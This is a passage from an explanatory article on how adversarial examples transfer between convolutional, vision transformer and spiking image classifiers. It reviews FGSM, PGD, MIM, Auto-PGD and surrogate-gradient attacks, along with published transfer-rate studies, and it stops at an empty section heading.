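# Transfer of adversarial examples between convolutional, transformer and spiking image classifiers, and attacks on several models at once

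## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. An adversarial example made for one classifier transfers if another classifier also mislabels it. This happens often, even with classifiers that the attacker has never examined.

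For years nearly all strong image classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), and transfer between them seemed normal. Vision transformers (ViTs) and spiking neural networks (SNNs) process images differently, and far fewer adversarial examples transfer between these three families. The size of the drop depends a good deal on the attack and on how one counts the results.

### The attacker and the budget

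Painting over the whole picture would make any classifier fail, so attacks work under a limit. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. This means $\|x - x_{adv}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image and $x_{adv}$ the altered one. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer between CNNs and ViTs with a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes) and 0.062 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). On the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, these budgets allow changes of about 8 and 16 steps. The budget is only a rough proxy for what people can see. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural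 Networks* (2018) notes that a larger epsilon raises the attacker's success rate but may make the change more visible.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and trained weights, so they can compute exactly how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker doesn't know either, but can send the model many slightly different images and observe its outputs, or attack their own model and hope that the result transfers. Most transfer experiments use untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance.

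### Four basic attacks

Training a neural network means computing how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, changes with each weight, and then adjusting the weights to lower the loss. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

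$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one number per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each number is positive, negative or zero, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full budget. The attack needs one backward pass through the network.

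Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. If the model has $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, then changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. Each input changes only slightly, but the effect on the output grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 × 3). With an average weight size of 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.031, the output changes by about 9.5, which could easily overturn a decision. They claim that real networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

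Linear enough is not linear, however. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), point out that the design goal of FGSM was speed and not the best possible example. One long step can overshoot if the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_i = P\big(x_{i-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_{i-1}} L(x_{i-1}, y; \theta))\big)$$

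The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection $P$ pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step would take it outside. Some versions start from a random point within the budget rather than from the clean image. PGD can be much stronger than FGSM. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, one large CNN labelled 85.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under FGSM and none under twenty steps of PGD.

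The momentum iterative method (MIM) changes the direction of each step by keeping a running total of past gradients, $g_i = \mu g_{i-1} + \nabla L / \|\nabla L\|_1$, and stepping along the sign of $g_i$. The factor $\mu$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. Because the total smooths out bumps in the loss surface, the attack is less likely to stall at a poor local maximum.

Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size by hand. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If too few of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check, it halves the step size. It also mixes part of the previous move into each new one. Auto-PGD reduced every model that Mahmood and colleagues tried to zero accuracy on all three datasets. So if an example made on a CNN doesn't fool a ViT, the reason isn't that the ViT resists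 attack in general.

### From image to label

A CNN applies small filters to an image. Each filter is a grid of weights, for example three pixels by three, and its output at each position is the weighted sum of the values around it. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the image. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function and combines the outputs with more filters, so units deep in the network depend on large regions of the image. A final linear layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. VGG-16 is a plain network of this type. ResNets add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Big Transfer models (BiT) are large ResNets trained first on a very large image set and then tuned on a smaller one; the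 "transfer" in their name refers to this reuse of learning, not to attacks.

A ViT cuts the image into square patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for its position. A self-attention layer then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better one patch's query matches another patch's key, the more the second patch's value contributes to the first patch's new vector. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Any patch can use information from any other from the first layer on, whereas an early CNN filter covers only a small area of neighbouring pixels. After the last layer, a linear classifier computes the class scores. In a name like ViT-L-16, the letter stands for the size (B has 12 layers,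 L has 24) and the number for the width of a patch in pixels.

The units of an SNN emit binary spikes over a series of time steps. In the common leaky integrate-and-fire model each unit keeps a running voltage:

$$V[t] = \lambda V[t-1] + \sum_i w_i S_i[t] - \vartheta\, O[t-1]$$

The incoming spikes $S_i$ add to the voltage according to their weights $w_i$, the factor λ lets old voltage leak away, and the unit fires ($O[t] = 1$) when the voltage reaches the threshold ϑ. The last term lowers the voltage after a spike. With a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.5 and a steady input of 0.7, the voltage is 0.7 at the first step and 1.05 at the second, so the unit fires. The voltage then drops to 0.225, climbs to about 0.81, and passes the threshold again at the fifth step. To classify a still picture, the network typically receives the same pixel values at every step, the first layer turns them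 into spikes, and the label is the class with the largest total output over all steps. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) used between 4 and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. A spiking network can have the same architecture as a CNN, and spiking versions of VGG-16 and ResNet are common. The attack changes, though, because a spike has no usable derivative, and the attacker must replace the derivative with a smooth function called a surrogate gradient.

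### Counting transfers

The model on which the attacker computes the example is the source model, and the model he then tries it against is the target model. Both Mahmood and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measure transfer in the same way. They collect $m$ images that both models label correctly, attack the source on each of them, and count how many of the results the target misclassifies:

$$T = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_{target}(A_{source}(x_k, y_k)) \neq y_k\,\big]$$

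$A_{source}$ is the attack, $C_{target}$ is the label the target returns, and the bracket equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. In both studies $m$ is 1,000.

Suppose there are only ten images, the source is a ViT and the target is a CNN. The figures are invented.

| Images after the attack | Source (ViT) | Target (CNN) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | wrong | wrong |
| 4 to 9 | wrong | right |
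| 10 | right | wrong |

The target misclassifies images 1, 2, 3 and 10, so the transfer rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Image 10 counts even though the attack on the source failed there, since nothing in the formula requires the source to be wrong. (Mahmood and colleagues first define a single transferred example more strictly, as one that every model involved misclassifies, and then leave the source out of the rate itself.)

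Suppose a defender runs both models together. The joint success rate is the share of the ten images that both models misclassify. Only images 1 to 3 qualify, which gives 30%. The average success rate is the mean of the two models' error rates, 90% for the source and 40% for the target, which gives 65%. It can never be lower than the joint rate, because an image that both models misclassify counts towards both error rates. A third convention counts an image as a success if at least one model misclassifies it, which gives 100% here.

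The right measure depends on the defence. If the defender picks one of the models at random for each image, the average is the attacker's expected success rate. If the attacker has to fool both models, the joint rate is the right measure. Xu and colleagues report joint rates and argue against the "any" rule because one very weak model would push the score to 100%, however well the others resisted the attack. This seems correct. They also list the work of Mahmood and colleagues among studies that use the joint measure, but the numbers in that work are averages. For an attack that optimises one image against a ViT and a BiT model at once, Mahmood and colleagues give a success rate of 74.0% on CIFAR-10, which is the average of the 72.7% of images that the ViT misclassified and the 75.3% that the BiT model did. Those two figures are consistent with any joint rate from 48.0% to 72.7%, so comparing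 the 74.0% directly with a joint rate from Xu and colleagues would overstate the older attack's relative success.

### Why one pair of models can have several transfer rates

A transfer rate describes a pair of models under one attack. Mahmood and colleagues made CIFAR-10 adversarial examples on ViT-L-16 and tested them on the smaller of their two BiT models. The transfer rate was 21.5% with FGSM, 17.9% with PGD and 42.5% with MIM. PGD transferred slightly less often than FGSM even though it was much stronger against the source model, where white-box accuracy was 56.3% under FGSM and 1.2% under PGD. This is probably because many small steps fit the image closely to the quirks of one model. To limit this effect, Mahmood and colleagues reduced PGD and MIM to ten steps in the transfer tests. In their main table, they report the highest of the three rates for each pair. Xu and colleagues do the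 same with four attacks, adding Auto-PGD. Both papers use only a few standard attacks, so a better attack could raise the reported rates.

The perturbation budget matters at least as much. Xu and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 CNN and a spiking ResNet, computing each example on only one of the two. When they raised epsilon from 0.031 to 0.059, the joint success rate rose from 16.4% to 44.2% for PGD and from 15.3% to 51.5% for Auto-PGD. Two models that show little transfer at one budget may therefore show much more when the budget is doubled.

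Transfer rates also vary by dataset. At the same budget of 0.031, ViT-L-16 misclassified 5.7% of the examples from the smaller BiT model on CIFAR-10 and 15.5% on CIFAR-100. With a hundred classes, there are more wrong labels close by, and the models are less accurate to begin with. Xu and colleagues attribute a similar rise in their own results to the lower accuracy. The rate on ImageNet was 11.8%, but the budget was twice as large and the ViT took bigger images, so the three numbers don't isolate the effect of the dataset.

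Xu and colleagues keep only images that both models label correctly before the attack. One of their spiking networks has a clean accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10, so it mislabels 18.9% of ordinary test images. Examples from ViT-L-16 transferred to it 8.1% of the time. If they had kept every image, and the network had still mislabeled the ones it already got wrong, the rate would have been roughly 25%, mostly from ordinary errors. The filter is therefore needed, but it also removes the images that are hard for either model. These are probably the easiest to attack, so the rate describes only clear cases. Each pair of models also gets its own set of images, so small differences between pairs deserve little weight.

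### How transfer came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they searched for a small change $r$ that minimises $c|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r, l)$ while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1, and then looked for the smallest $c$ at which the model classifies $x + r$ as $l$. The result approximates the closest image to $x$ that the model classifies as $l$. This method predates FGSM and is much slower.

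Szegedy and colleagues had expected such finely tuned changes to be specific to one training run. But networks with different layer sizes misclassified some of the same images, and so did networks trained on a separate half of the data. The published measurements came from small, non-convolutional classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues said only that first trials with a CNN gave them reason to expect similar behaviour. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in one with two layers of 100 units, and the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either network, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the errors. The rates may be low partly because the method stops at the smallest change that fools the source network, which may be too small to cross the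 target network's decision boundary.

At least one figure in that early table overstates transfer, because Szegedy and colleagues did not limit the test to images that both models label correctly. A heavily constrained linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the adversarial examples made for another linear model, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so ordinary error accounts for nearly all of the first figure.

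Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar asymmetry a year later. They compared an ordinary MNIST network with a larger one they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. FGSM examples generated from the hardened network produced a 40.9% error rate in the ordinary one, while examples from the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate in the hardened one. Mahmood and colleagues credit *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) with showing transfer between CNNs on MNIST, and *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) with showing it on ImageNet.

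Hiding a model's weights therefore offers less protection than one might hope. An attacker who can only send images to the target and see the labels it returns can use them to train a source model. He has full access to the source model, so he can run a white-box attack on it and submit the resulting images to the target. The choice of source model seemed to matter little when the target was a CNN. Mahmood and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10, using VGG-16 as the source and giving the attacker all of the training images. Under this attack, a ResNet's accuracy was 4.8% and a ViT's was 46.8%. The ViT had also been pretrained on a much larger image set, so its architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

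## How often do adversarial examples transfer between CNNs and vision transformers?

ViTs are no harder to fool than CNNs once the attacker has the weights. Like Auto-PGD, the slower Carlini and Wagner attack made every model Mahmood and colleagues tested mislabel every image, and PGD left no model with more than 1.9% of its labels correct. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on ten ImageNet models, seven of which used self-attention. With a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), the error rates ran from 98.4% to 100%. They conclude from a wider set of attacks that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, but there is hardly any difference under PGD at this budget.

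A low transfer rate therefore means only that examples made on one model mostly miss the weak spots of the other.

### The 2021 transfer tests

Mahmood and colleagues knew of no earlier large study of transfer between CNNs and ViTs. Their eight CIFAR models were three plain ViTs, a hybrid that combines self-attention with a ResNet-50, two BiT models, and two ordinary ResNets with 56 and 164 layers. Their seven ImageNet models were three ViTs, two BiT models and two ResNets. Two of the three ImageNet ViTs were versions of ViT-L-16, one for images 224 pixels wide and the other for images 512 pixels wide.

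Each published rate is the highest that FGSM, PGD or MIM achieved at the budgets given earlier. For CIFAR, Mahmood and colleagues also trained a second copy of each model to measure how often adversarial examples from one copy fooled the other.

It is easy to read their results the wrong way round. According to the caption of the main table, the rows are the source models, but according to the body text the columns are. The caption must be right, because the cases that the text works through match the numbers only if the rows are the sources. These are some of the CIFAR-10 rates:

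| Source ↓ / Target → | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-101x3 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 99.6% | 88.9% | 45.0% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| BiT-101x3 | 20.3% | 13.7% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-164 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 83.6% | 85.7% |

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-164, a much deeper network, 87.2% of the time, but fooled ViT-L-16 only 5.3% of the time. Examples made on either ResNet fooled the other about as often as they fooled a second copy of the model they were made on, so depth hardly affected transfer within that family.

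One figure in the table may be a copying error. The detailed results give the same 13.7% for FGSM and PGD from BiT-101x3 to ViT-L-16, while these two attacks fooled the other transformers between 0.4% and 5.6% of the time. MIM gives 12.0% for this pair, so the rate is low either way.

### ViT examples usually transfer better than CNN examples

Adversarial examples made against BiT-101x3 fooled ViT-L-16 in 13.7% of cases, but those made against ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-101x3 in 44.7%. The averages of the published rates for each pair of families, given below, show how general this asymmetry is. They leave out the hybrid and the second copies.

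| Source → target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT → another ViT | 73% | 82% | 59% |
| BiT → the other BiT | 64% | 65% | 26% |
| ResNet → the other ResNet | 85% | 72% | 88% |
| ViT → BiT | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| BiT → ViT | 11% | 25% | 10% |
| ViT → ResNet | 16% | 11% | 37% |
| ResNet → ViT | 7% | 20% | 24% |
| BiT → ResNet | 8% | 5% | 18% |
| ResNet → BiT | 17% | 29% | 40% |

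In all 18 pairings of a ViT with a BiT model across the three datasets, adversarial examples made against the ViT fooled the BiT model more often than the BiT model's examples fooled the ViT. The difference was large.

Results with ordinary ResNets were less consistent. ViT examples fooled ResNets more often than ResNet examples fooled ViTs on CIFAR-10 and, with one exception, on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 the opposite was true in all six pairings, and ResNet examples fooled ViTs nearly twice as often as ViT examples fooled ResNets. Mahmood and colleagues don't comment on this reversal. Accuracy on clean images doesn't seem to explain it, since one would expect less accurate models to be easier to fool, and the ResNets labelled only 72% to 74% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with more than 91% for the ViTs.

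The asymmetry appears under all three attacks, so it doesn't come from reporting only the best one, which might have happened to suit ViTs. From the smaller BiT model to ViT-L-16, the CIFAR-10 rates were 4.1% with FGSM, 0.6% with PGD and 5.7% with MIM. The corresponding rates given earlier for the other direction were all far higher.

The detailed results also show how little momentum helped a ResNet's examples to reach a ViT. From ResNet-56 to ResNet-164, the rate was 57.0% with FGSM, 71.3% with PGD and 87.2% with MIM. From ResNet-56 to ViT-L-16, it was 5.3%, 1.4% and 5.2%. MIM was by far the best attack within the family, but across families it did no better than a single FGSM step. (More elaborate attacks on a single source model do better, and a later section covers them.)

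### Pairs that don't fit the families

On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples transferred poorly between BiT models and ResNets even though both are CNNs, so the gap is not simply one between convolution and self-attention. ResNet-56 examples fooled BiT-101x3 11.8% of the time, and BiT-101x3 examples fooled ResNet-56 7.8% of the time. ViT-L-16 examples fooled BiT-101x3 much more often than examples from either ResNet did. Mahmood and colleagues therefore treat ViTs, BiT models and ResNets as three groups, and describe low transfer between groups as a general trend, not an absolute rule.

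Training history could be part of the reason. The ViTs and BiT models in this study were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image set, and the ResNets were not. In a smaller version of the black-box test described earlier, Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and tried three source models against ViT-L-16:

- With VGG-16 as the source, ViT-L-16 still labelled 84.4% of the adversarial examples correctly.
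- With a ViT-B-32 trained from scratch, it labelled 92.4% correctly.
- With a ViT-B-32 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, it labelled 53.0% correctly.

Adversarial examples made on a ViT without pre-training transferred to another ViT less often than those made on a CNN. A ViT trained from scratch on so few images is probably a poor classifier, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pre-training from that of how well the source model classifies. Still, the result suggests that adversarial examples can transfer poorly between two models of the same architecture family.

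The ImageNet results also include exceptions. Adversarial examples transferred between the two BiT models only 24.9% and 28.0% of the time, depending on the direction, while ResNet-50 examples fooled the smaller BiT model 55.3% of the time. Examples from every source fooled the larger model, BiT-152x4, only 24.4% to 27.4% of the time, which explains much of this inconsistency.

Transfer also depended on image size. ViT-L-16 examples fooled ViT-B-16 90.9% of the time when both models took images 224 pixels wide, but only 28.0% when the source was the 512-pixel version. Examples from the 512-pixel version fooled ResNet-50 about as often (28.4%). A 512-pixel image has to be shrunk before a 224-pixel model can classify it, which probably destroys much of a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. A low transfer rate between two models may therefore reflect how they prepare their input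 rather than how they process it.

Examples made on the hybrid, a transformer with added convolutions, transferred well to other models, but the hybrid itself was hard to fool. On CIFAR-10, its examples fooled the two BiT models 61.0% and 58.0% of the time. They fooled the ResNets 26.7% and 29.0% of the time, more often than any plain ViT's examples did. BiT examples fooled the hybrid only 4.7% and 7.2% of the time, and ViT-L-16 examples fooled it 30.3% of the time. The added convolutions evidently didn't make the transformer easier to fool with CNN examples.

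### Other attacks and other training

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested transfer in 2021, on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models labelled correctly. They compared three CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet) with plain ViTs and several transformers that had added components for local detail. They confirmed with FGSM that transfer between families was low, and they also found that transfer within a family fell as the models grew larger.

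Aldahdooh and colleagues repeated the test with RayS and the Square attack, two query-based black-box attacks that compute no gradients. Examples found by querying transformers fooled CNNs much more often than examples found by querying CNNs fooled transformers. A difference in how useful gradients are in the two families therefore can't fully explain the asymmetry. The researchers suggest that the perturbations mostly disturb local features, to which they think ViTs are less sensitive.

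Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, found the same asymmetry under different conditions. They compared a ViT, two ResNets and three models they class as hybrids: ConViT, DeiT and Swin. ConViT adds a bias towards nearby patches to self-attention. DeiT has no convolutions but learns from a CNN teacher. Swin computes self-attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. It also merges patches as the network gets deeper, so it builds up its representation of an image in stages, much as a CNN does.

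All six models were pre-trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10, which has ten classes of somewhat larger photographs. They kept the images that all six labelled correctly, between 4,542 and 7,517 per dataset, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, half what Mahmood and colleagues allowed on CIFAR.

They gave each model two scores. Transmissibility combines the rates at which its examples fooled the other five models, and receivability combines the rates at which it fell for theirs. Both are normalised Euclidean norms (the square root of the sum of squares), so high rates weigh more than they would in a plain average. On CIFAR-100 the scores were:

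| Model | Transmissibility (as source) | Receivability (as target) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Hybrids (average of three) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ResNets (average of two) | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The hybrids fell between the ViT and the ResNets on both measures. The same order held on CIFAR-10 and, much more weakly, on STL-10.

Li and colleagues conclude that defenders should prefer transformers and that attackers should use them as source models. The advice to defenders seems too strong, because a ViT is a good defence only if the attacker doesn't use another ViT. The six models included only one plain ViT, so it was never tested on examples made with a closely related model, whereas each ResNet was tested on examples made with the other. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues on CIFAR-10, 88.9% of the examples made with ViT-B-16 fooled ViT-L-16.

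A ViT may be the best single source of adversarial examples against an unknown mixture of models, but an attacker who suspects the target is a ResNet should use a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, Mahmood and colleagues found that ViT examples fooled ResNets 11% of the time on average, while examples made on one ResNet fooled the other 72% of the time.

Li and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose the small budget because many of their models showed a transfer rate of 100% at 8/255, which left nothing to compare. At that same budget, Mahmood and colleagues found rates near 5% from ResNets to ViT-L-16 on CIFAR-10. The two results may not contradict each other, since Li and colleagues don't say which pairs reached 100%. Retraining only the last layer, which leaves the rest of the network as it was for ImageNet, may also make classifiers easy to fool. Transfer rates therefore depend on training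 as well as architecture.

### Does the gap persist in 2025 and 2026?

The figures from 2021 describe models that are now old, so it's worth asking whether recent tests find the same thing. For plain attacks from a CNN, they do. The clearest numbers come from a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style images, at a budget of 16/255 (0.063), and tried them on three other CNNs and four transformers. PiT and Visformer are, like Swin, transformers that take over some of the design of CNNs. The PGD in this table starts from the clean image:

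| Target | FGSM | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (CNN) | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 (CNN) | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% |
| Inception-v3 (CNN) | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| Swin (transformer) | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| PiT (transformer) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% |
| ViT (transformer) | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, every CNN was easier to fool than every transformer under every attack. With MIM, the average success rate was 50% against the CNNs and 23% against the transformers. Mahmood and colleagues had measured 23.8% from ResNet-50 to ViT-B-16 with the same attack and nearly the same perturbation budget, so these results show no sign that the gap has narrowed.

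Wang and colleagues include images that the target misclassifies even without an attack, which raises the transfer rate for a less accurate model such as VGG-16. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' figures for ordinary ImageNet images, VGG-16's error rate is about ten percentage points higher than ViT-B-16's. The transfer rates for VGG-16 and the ViT under MIM differ by 43 points, so ordinary errors could explain only a small part of the difference.

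The table also shows variation within each family. Under PGD, Inception-v3 is only two points from Swin, much closer than it is to VGG-16. The plain ViT was a harder target than the three transformers with CNN-like features. This fits the study by Li and colleagues, where the hybrids fell in the middle, but not the CIFAR results for the ResNet hybrid. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), a study of targeted attacks, partly supports the ordering. It reports that ViT-B/16 and PiT resisted much better than Visformer, but does not establish why.

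Other recent work reports similar results, mostly with stronger attacks than the plain ones. In *NAT* (2025), an improved attack built on VGG-16 fooled 16 CNNs 84.0% of the time on average, but seven transformers only 25.0% of the time when it had one attempt per image. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) compares a range of gradient attacks in both directions between Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16, and the ViT was the better source for every attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compare PGD with a newer attack called MIG at a budget of 16/255. They report that MIG transfers between CNNs and ViTs and that PGD does not. The claim about PGD is too absolute, given the 7.5% to 15.7% that Wang and colleagues measured for it, but it agrees with the general finding that PGD transfers poorly between families.

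Transfer within each family remains high. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, reports success rates of 91.1% to 93.4% from one ViT to another and 72% to 82.4% from one CNN to another. The ViT rates are close to the 89% to 91% that Mahmood and colleagues found on ImageNet for models with the same input size.

However, some recent tests use older models. All seven targets in the table above are designs from 2021 or earlier. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues included ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN that borrows many features from transformers. If the gap depends on such design choices rather than on convolution itself, it should be smaller for ConvNeXt.

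## How is a spiking network attacked when a spike has no usable gradient?

FGSM and PGD need a gradient for every pixel, but each unit of an SNN contains a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore estimate the gradient, and a poor estimate can make a fragile SNN appear robust. The estimate also affects every adversarial example generated with an SNN as the source model. It is not needed when the SNN is only the target, because classifying an image takes only a forward pass.

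### One neuron over four time steps

The voltage equation given earlier needs a second equation for the spike, which Xu and colleagues write as

$$O[t] = u(V[t] - \vartheta)$$

where $u$ is the step function, which equals 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise. Suppose the threshold ϑ is 1, the leak factor λ is 0.5, and the neuron gets the same total input at each of four time steps. These are its voltages for three different inputs:

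| Input per step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 (spike) | 0.13 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.16 (spike) | 0.24 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.01 (spike) | 0.17 | 0.76 |

Raising the input from 0.60 to 0.66 changes the voltage at every step, but the output is still one spike at step 3. Raising the input to 0.67 moves the spike to step 2. The output is constant for all inputs from about 0.571 to just under 0.667 and then jumps, so its derivative is zero within that range and undefined at the jump.

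In the second row, the neuron's voltage is 0.99 at step 2, so a tiny increase in the input would make it fire early. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies neurons close to the threshold as a key limit on the robustness of directly trained SNNs.

Many SNNs use a hard reset, which sets the voltage to zero after a spike instead of subtracting the threshold. The voltage at step 4 in the first row would then be 0.60, but the problem with the derivative would be the same.

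### Replacing the derivative

To attack an SNN, one can unroll it in time and treat each time step as a further layer. Backpropagation then runs through the layers and the time steps together, so researchers call it spatio-temporal backpropagation. For one neuron, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V[t]} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial O[t]}\, u'(V[t]-\vartheta) + \lambda \frac{\partial L}{\partial V[t+1]}$$

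The first term is the voltage's effect on the loss through the neuron's spike. The second is its effect through the voltage left over for the next step, and is absent at the last step. Since $u'$ is zero, the gradient is zero at the last step and therefore at every earlier step. The gradient at the pixels is also zero, so FGSM would return the original image, because the sign of zero is zero.

The attacker therefore puts a surrogate gradient $g$ in the place of $u'$. A common choice is the arctangent surrogate:

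$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}, \qquad x = V[t] - \vartheta$$

The arctangent surrogate derivative is a bell-shaped curve centred on the threshold, and α sets its sharpness. It is named after its integral, an arctangent curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping like the real step function. With α = 2 the formula becomes $1/(1+\pi^2x^2)$, the version Xu and colleagues use. For the four voltages in the first row of the table, it gives 0.39, 0.91, 0.98 and 0.12, while the true derivative is zero at all four. Neurons with voltages near the threshold therefore contribute most to the estimated gradient.

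The attacker uses $g$ only in the backward pass. In the forward pass the neurons still emit real spikes, so an attack succeeds only if the actual SNN mislabels the image.

The width of the surrogate curve is hard to choose. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the curve is very sharp, most neurons fall outside its peak and their gradients vanish, while if it is very flat, gradients flow everywhere but no longer reflect how the loss changes.

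### Two ways to build an SNN and two ways to feed it

A converted SNN starts from the weights of a trained CNN. This works because the firing rate of a spiking neuron can approximate the output of an ordinary unit. Without a leak, a neuron with steady input $I$ and threshold $\vartheta$ fires about $I/\vartheta$ times per step, up to a maximum of one. The approximation is imperfect, so copying the weights lowers accuracy, and developers have to rebalance the weights and thresholds or tune the network further. A directly trained SNN learns its weights from scratch by backpropagation with a surrogate gradient.

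An attacker who has the original CNN can avoid the spikes by attacking the CNN and giving the resulting adversarial image to the SNN converted from that CNN. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* that attacking through a non-spiking version of the network ignores gradient information in the time dimension. They instead computed gradients in the SNN itself, over both layers and time steps.

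Images are usually fed to an SNN by direct encoding, which presents the same pixel values at every time step. The pixels remain ordinary numbers, so the usual perturbation budget applies, and the gradient for a pixel is the sum of its gradients over all the time steps. Poisson encoding instead turns each pixel into a random 0 or 1 at every step, with brighter pixels more likely to become 1. Xu and colleagues use direct encoding throughout and say it can cut the time an SNN needs to produce an answer by a factor of 5 to 100.

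Poisson encoding makes attacks harder because the gradient is noisy. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) treats the derivative of the encoder as 1, since the average of the random bits equals the pixel value. Five steps of PGD then fooled a spiking VGG-11 57.1% of the time with Poisson encoding, compared with 99.8% with direct encoding. Poisson encoding also lowered clean accuracy from 93.0% to 86.7%. It is unclear how much of the difference in attack success is real robustness, because PGD did slightly worse than a single FGSM step on the Poisson network, which suggests that the noise hindered the attack.

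Some SNNs take their input from event cameras, which record changes in brightness as separate events. If the input is binary, an attacker can't change a pixel slightly and has to flip it completely. Lun and colleagues use gradients to shortlist pixels, test how flipping each one affects the loss, and then undo the unnecessary flips. On an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, they fooled an SNN 82% of the time with fewer than 800 flips, or 0.24% of the input. The transfer tests in this field mostly use ordinary images.

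### Seven estimators on the same networks

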